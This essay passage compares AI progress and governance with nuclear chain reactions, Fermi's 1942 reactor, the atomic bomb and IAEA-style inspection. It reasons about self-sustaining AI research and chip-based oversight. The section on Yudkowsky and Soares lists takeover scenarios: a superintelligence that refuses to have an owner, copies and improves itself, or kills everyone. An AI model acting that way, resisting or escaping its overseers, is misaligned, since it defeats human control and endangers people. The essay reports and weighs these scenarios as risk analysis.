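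Conitzer also considers AI that knows far more than people about everything except what it is like to be a person. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, so she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Similarly, a machine might know all about the nerves involved in pain but not what pain feels like. People would then have information the machine needed, and alignment would largely consist of finding ways to supply it. Conitzer admits that the ant comparison doesn't help much with this case, because the humans in his memoirs have experiences of their own.

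Finally, people might build AI that is not superintelligent but can build something that is. Preventing it from doing so would be an ordinary control problem that does not depend on the comparison with ants. If people instead wanted its help in aligning its successor, Conitzer expects that it would know about as little as they did, since it could not see the world as a superintelligence would either. Methods that work on a machine slightly more intelligent than people would be enough only until that machine, or people using it, built a much more intelligent one.

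## AI as atomic energy

If each machine can build a more capable one, progress in AI might resemble a nuclear chain reaction, in which every atom that splits can cause others to split. People also compare AI with atomic energy for other reasons. Some recall that a great physicist dismissed atomic power a few years before it arrived, and suspect today's AI sceptics of making the same mistake. Others think that AI is about as dangerous as nuclear weapons and that governments should therefore control it in a similar way.

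### Turing's atomic pile

The comparison with a chain reaction is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) used it while discussing Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. Lovelace was writing in the 1840s about a planned mechanical computer. Turing pictured someone putting an idea into a machine, which responds briefly and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

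Turing then compared the machine to an atomic pile, the early name for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, a neutron that enters from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance keeps growing until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, which he called supercritical, one idea can grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too. He did not claim to have shown that it could, and described the passage as "recitations tending to produce belief".

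Turing asked how many ideas follow from one idea, not whether a machine becomes more intelligent. A mathematician can spend forty years working out the consequences of a single idea without becoming more intelligent. Some AI systems of 2026 may already be supercritical in his sense, since they can work on a problem for days and find a proof that nobody suggested to them. But the underlying model doesn't become more capable as it works. An intelligence explosion would require ideas about how to build better machines, and those machines would have to produce more such ideas.

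### The multiplication factor

When a neutron hits a uranium atom in a nuclear pile, the atom may split and release energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the pile, other materials absorb some, and the rest split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. Suppose a pile starts with 1,000 neutrons and gets no more from outside.

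| k | Neutrons after 100 generations | Neutrons after 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 366 | Almost certainly none |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.01 | 2,705 | About 21 million |

A bigger pile has a higher k because it has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1 and the reaction can sustain itself. It depends on the material's shape and purity.

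A few uranium atoms are always splitting spontaneously, even in a pile below the critical mass. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, every neutron from these spontaneous splits leads to 1 + k + k² + … neutrons in total, which adds up to 1/(1 − k). The total is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when k is 0.99 and about 1,700 when k is 0.9994. Activity therefore rises steeply as k gets close to 1, but it still levels off as long as k stays below 1.

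By the same sum, feedback in AI research could be powerful without being explosive. Suppose each improvement in AI leads to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.5, people and AI together make twice as many improvements as people would have made alone. METR's estimate that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before would be compatible with a k of 0.5 or less. If k is 0.9, there are ten times as many improvements, which would transform the world, but progress would still die away if the human researchers stopped contributing. Progress can continue without them only if k is 1 or more.

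### The reactor in Chicago

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) uses the first nuclear reactor to argue that repeating the same small step can lead to an abrupt change. Enrico Fermi's team built the reactor in late 1942, in a squash court under the stands of a stadium at the University of Chicago. They stacked layers of graphite bricks, many of which held lumps of uranium. Layer 57 looked much like layer 56, but adding it raised k, the average number of new fissions caused by each fission, from below 1 to above 1.

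Fermi knew roughly when the pile would become critical. Every night his team left a piece of indium foil near its centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made the foil. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) reports 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each reading and plotted the results. They fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54, and the curve pointed to zero at about layer 56, where the pile would become critical.

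Strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting during construction. On 2 December the physicist George Weil pulled out the last cadmium rod in stages. The US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) reports that the neutron count rose after each stage and then levelled off where Fermi had predicted. In the afternoon Fermi asked Weil to pull the rod out another foot and announced that this time the count would "climb and continue to climb". It did, although the pile produced no more than about half a watt that day.

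The reaction grew slowly enough to control because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, leave a splitting atom immediately. In an example from *Generation Time*, a page of reactor training material, prompt neutrons produce the next generation within 0.00005 seconds. When k is 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 generations. If all the neutrons were prompt, that would take 0.06 seconds, and the reaction would grow more than 100,000-fold in one second.

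About 0.65 per cent of the neutrons from uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits most easily, come from fragments of the split atoms, which release them an average of 12.5 seconds after the split. These delayed neutrons stretch the average generation to 0.0813 seconds, so the number of neutrons takes about 94 seconds to double. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account from 1945, compares the effect to inertia.

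So few neutrons can make such a difference because the reaction would die out without them. If k is 1.0006 and 0.65 per cent of the neutrons are delayed, the prompt ones alone give a k of only about 0.994, so the reaction cannot grow until the delayed ones arrive. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. According to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993), the power could then rise by several thousand per cent in less than a second. Such a reactor would probably wreck itself, though it would not explode like an atomic bomb.

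Popular accounts of the experiment slightly misstate how fast the reaction grew. Fermi and Smyth both confirm that k was about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. Yudkowsky adds that the neutrons doubled every two minutes, but Fermi's report gives a doubling time of about one minute and a "relaxation time" of about two. Physicists normally use "relaxation time" for the time a quantity takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Smyth explained it as the doubling time, which may be where the two-minute figure comes from. The Department of Energy's formula gives a doubling time of about 68 seconds, which supports Fermi. The reaction may have doubled more slowly that afternoon if part of the rod was still in the pile, but then k would have been below 1.0006.

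*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that radioactivity rose 16,000-fold, which assumes 14 doublings in 28 minutes. The 28 minutes are doubtful because sources disagree about the timing. The Department of Energy's history puts the start of the reaction at 3:25, but a footnote gives the official time as 3:36, only 17 minutes before the shutdown. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) reports that the pile was critical for just 4.5 minutes. The 16,000 is therefore an estimate based on uncertain figures. Correcting it would barely affect Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only that k, the neutron multiplication factor, exceeded 1.

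### From uranium to software

Yudkowsky remarks that if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, he would have put students in Chicago in danger. That is true, but even somebody who knew no nuclear physics might have worried when the foil readings nearly tripled between layers 51 and 54. AI researchers can measure how fast models improve, but they have no equivalent of the foil to show how close AI research is to sustaining itself.

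AI research may not have a stable multiplication factor, k. Yudkowsky himself points out that a software improvement, unlike a fission, works only once on the same line of code, so each improvement has to be new. He suggests looking at the process from a distance and asking what the average k is. That average could change as easy ideas ran out and the machines got better at finding hard ones, whereas uranium atoms don't become harder to split because others have already split.

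Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that Fermi had a precise theory he had tested, and that the argument about AI had nothing comparable. The objection is fair. The reactor shows that a self-sustaining process can have a sharp threshold, but it is not evidence that AI research has one or is close to it.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky gave another reason not to rely on the comparison. An AI system with a goal might look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, as companies do when a supplier raises its prices, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push out a cadmium rod. He therefore thought economics was a better guide than physics. He also warned against choosing a favourite growth curve from history and assuming AI will follow it. Chess programs, computer chips, scientific papers and human evolution all improved in different ways, so he wanted researchers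 to model the causes instead.

Delayed neutrons are the most useful part of the comparison because AI research also has fast and slow steps. A model can write code in minutes, but training a large model takes weeks or months and building a chip factory takes years. If AI research needs the slow steps to sustain itself, people will have time to react even when k is above 1. If software improvements alone are enough to sustain it, growth could be as fast as the software allows. A small change in how much AI research depends on new hardware could therefore greatly change the speed of progress, just as a small increase in k would have greatly sped up the reaction in Chicago.

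Fermi's reactor experiment looks reckless by modern standards. His team worked in the middle of a large city, without a containment building, and some of the people who stacked the bricks were high-school dropouts waiting to be drafted. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nothing went wrong because Fermi understood the process, and that official-looking safety rules would not have helped a team that didn't. They think AI developers are very far from Fermi's level of understanding.

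They are right about the difference in understanding, but they understate Fermi's precautions. One safety rod dropped automatically if the reaction became too strong, and it did so before lunch because someone had set the limit too low. Another rod hung from a rope, with a physicist standing ready to cut it with an axe. Three more people waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it. Fermi reports that any single cadmium strip was enough to stop the reaction, so his team would have had a good chance of stopping it even if his theory had been somewhat wrong.

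The theory was somewhat wrong. The pile became critical at about three-quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates, and Smyth calls it fortunate that the control strips were already in place. Fermi could correct his estimate because he measured the pile as it grew and because the researchers had already built about thirty smaller piles that could not become critical. AI developers can also experiment with small models, but some abilities appear only in large ones.

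Understanding the physics of nuclear weapons didn't prevent every surprise. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react.

### A pile and a bomb

People who remember that nuclear weapons arrived suddenly may conclude that powerful AI will too. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this inference confuses the sudden change in a single nuclear pile when it becomes critical with the jump in the power of explosives between 1940 and 1945.

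In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945 weighed a little under 5 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes of TNT.

This jump came mainly from the source of the energy, not from chain reactions, which older explosives also used. Chemical explosives rearrange the bonds between atoms, while nuclear ones split the nucleus. A kilogram of uranium-235 would release nearly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT if every atom split. Bomb makers could not have used an intermediate energy source first, because none exists in nature.

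Grace argues that the need for a critical mass can explain only a tiny part of the jump. A bomb with too little uranium doesn't explode, so nobody could start with feeble nuclear bombs and gradually improve them. But scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if engineers had spent those years making steadily stronger nuclear bombs, explosives would still have gained about a thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

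Grace sees no obvious counterpart to this jump in AI. An equivalent would be a new source of intelligence thousands of times as powerful as existing methods, with nothing in between. She can't rule that out, just as a chemist in 1930 couldn't have ruled out nuclear explosives. But the power of the first atomic bombs doesn't make such a discovery in AI more likely, so anyone who thinks AI could improve explosively has to argue from the feedback in AI research.

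### Rutherford and Szilard

Ernest Rutherford discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911. Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* reports that he thought great stores of energy might lie inside it but were locked away. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London from Nazi Germany, read about the speech in The Times. Soon afterwards he had the idea that if splitting an atom with one neutron released two more, the reaction could sustain itself. Fermi's reactor was running on this principle nine years later.

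People tell this story to warn against trusting experts who consider superintelligence impossible or very distant. It shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong about their own field. But it gives little reason to think that today's sceptics are wrong, partly because people remember it for being unusual. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions and five of them later succeed. A book about those five would make the experts look foolish, although they were right about the other 95. Measuring how reliable such dismissals are would require counting the forgotten cases too.

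Enthusiasts have also been wrong about atomic energy. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Neither his mistake nor Rutherford's is a good argument for or against superintelligence.

Rutherford's judgement was also more reasonable than the story suggests. In the experiments he knew, physicists fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed, so they used far more energy than they got back. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before, and nobody knew that uranium could split. Szilard had the right idea but did not know which element would make it work. He searched for years without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer much point in maintaining it. That month, the Berlin chemists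 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium splits.

Fermi had already split uranium atoms in Rome in 1934, but he thought he had made new, heavier elements, and it took nearly five years for anyone to notice the mistake. This is arguably a better warning for AI researchers than Rutherford's speech, because it shows that researchers can produce something important without recognising it. It is no basis for estimating how likely that is with AI.

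Within months of the discovery of fission, Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia University measured the neutrons released when uranium split and found that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi had put the chance at about 10 per cent and called it remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. By the same reasoning, people who think superintelligence is unlikely can still have good reason to prepare for it.

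### The danger of extinction

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares the severity of these dangers, not how they work, since pandemics and nuclear war have little in common beyond the number of people they could kill.

Some critics still think the comparison is misleading. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to likening AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because such all-or-nothing thinking made the arms race more dangerous. It instead compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests far from the war. The damage would spread through many connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

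Nuclear winter is a better comparison for gradual harms, such as disinformation and growing dependence on AI, than for a takeover by a hostile superintelligence, which could be sudden. Comparing AI to a nuclear winter rather than a nuclear launch also suggests different precautions. A government that fears a single disastrous launch will concentrate on a few dangerous machines, while one that fears a slow cascade will pay more attention to hospitals, elections and food supplies.

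### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that countries are not secretly using nuclear material to make weapons. Several prominent people have proposed something similar for AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mentions a proposal from António Guterres, the head of the United Nations. Altman and others at OpenAI have also proposed such an agency, and Hassabis pointed to the IAEA as a guide in a 2025 interview. Altman has also suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations in the United States. A national licensing body would be much easier to set up, but it could not stop a company in another country.

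AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three objections, one of which is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so governments could restrict it without disrupting most businesses. Similar restrictions on AI would affect banks, schools and farms.

Another objection is that AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. Anyone with a trained model can copy it at almost no cost.

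The last objection is that even one crude atomic bomb changes how other countries treat its owner, whereas AI's military value rises gradually with its quality. AI Frontiers concedes that a superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven. This concession matters because Altman and others at OpenAI proposed an agency mainly with superintelligence in mind. AI Frontiers makes a strong case against treating every chatbot like a reactor, but a weaker one against special rules for the few most powerful systems.

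Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear inspectors know what to look for. A country can run ordinary power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, so either activity is a warning sign. AI has no such line between peaceful and harmful use, because a system that helps chemists design a medicine could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments would also have to supervise private companies, which built 51 notable AI models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

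Both articles recommend other examples. AI Frontiers suggests bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero want countries to agree on behaviour when they can't limit the technology itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their warships, without giving up any ships. Countries could similarly notify one another of dangerous AI incidents and upcoming large training runs. They could also share safety technology, just as the Americans shared with the Soviets the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

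Such agreements would help against accidents and misuse, but much less against a superintelligence that its developers couldn't control, because it would not be bound by their promises.

Under the treaty that IAEA inspectors enforce, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept full inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers mostly choose which of their civilian sites to open. An exact copy of this arrangement for AI would allow inspectors into countries that were far behind and largely exempt the United States and China, where a superintelligence is most likely to appear first. The IAEA also came late, opening twelve years after Hiroshima, when three countries already had the bomb.

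### Bombs that do not plan

Yudkowsky and Soares instead complain that the comparison makes AI sound too safe. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists ten differences between nuclear weapons and superintelligence.

| Nuclear weapons | Superintelligence, as Yudkowsky and Soares see it |
|---|---|
| They are not smarter than humanity. | It would be. |
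| They do not copy themselves. | It could. |
| They do not improve themselves. | It could. |
| Most realistic nuclear wars would leave survivors. | It could kill everyone. |
| No investors pay for stockpiles to grow tenfold every year. | Companies race to expand AI with investors' money. |
| Engineers can calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be. | Nobody can do this for an AI system. |
| They make no plans, and the country that builds one owns it. | It could decide that it would rather not have an owner. |
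| Almost everyone agrees that they kill people if they go off. | Experts disagree about whether it would be dangerous. |
| Building one does not allow anyone to deploy 100,000 more a week later. | Developers could copy it that quickly. |
| World leaders work hard to avoid nuclear war. | No similar effort exists. |

Some of these differences are facts about the world today. Investors pay for the rapid expansion of AI, and developers copy models easily. Other differences depend on the argument about losing control. A superintelligence would be smarter than people by definition, but whether it would resist its owners or kill everyone is disputed. Someone who doubts that argument can accept about half of the list and still think nuclear weapons are more dangerous.

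The differences in people's attitudes may also be temporary. Opinion about nuclear explosions was once less settled than the list implies. In the late 1950s the American government planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with hydrogen bombs. Governments became more careful after they saw what the weapons could do. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence, whereas engineers can learn from a nuclear power station that explodes.

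Yudkowsky and Soares also mention two ways in which AI could be easier to manage. Engineers can't change the physics of a reactor, but developers who fully understood AI could choose how its mind worked. Nobody is near that level of understanding. AI could also help researchers with alignment, though Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help much, because people have no good way to judge its solutions.

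Like Yudkowsky and Soares, AI Frontiers stresses that AI is easier to copy than a bomb. AI Frontiers infers that governments can't stop AI from spreading and should regulate how people use it. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same fact as a reason to stop anyone from building a superintelligence, since no one could recall it afterwards. They disagree with AI Frontiers mainly about whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

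### Chips instead of uranium

Supporters of an atomic agency for AI answer the objection about scarce ingredients by pointing out that training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Klyman and Piliero, who reject most of the nuclear comparison, accept this part of it. They estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

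The supply chain is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design. A large data centre is also hard to hide, because 100,000 leading chips use well over 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as a small city.

AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips into China despite American export controls, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make equally good ones. Smuggling is a more serious problem for a rule meant to keep every advanced chip out of a country than for a limit on the largest training runs, because anyone breaking that limit would have to smuggle tens of thousands of chips and run them together unnoticed.

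Access to chips can also limit what people do with a stolen model. A thief can carry a model away on a few disks, but needs a great many chips to run a million copies of it. Restricting uranium doesn't limit the use of a finished bomb in the same way, because the bomb needs no more uranium.

Recent proposals focus more on inspecting companies. A later article from AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could enforce a slowdown without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a lot from such access, but also that a company may keep much of the evidence from the public to protect its secrets. A Chinese auditor in an American laboratory would worry the company and its government much more than METR does. The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would also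 need some kind of inspectors.

The hardest problem for any limit based on chips is that the number needed for a given result, AI's equivalent of a critical mass, keeps shrinking. A bare sphere of uranium-235 still becomes critical at about 50 kilograms, as it did in 1945. But if algorithms continue to become six times more efficient each year, a result that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 2,800 in two years and 13 in five. The trend may well slow before then. If it doesn't, inspectors who began with a few enormous data centres would end up having to check computers owned by thousands of ordinary businesses.
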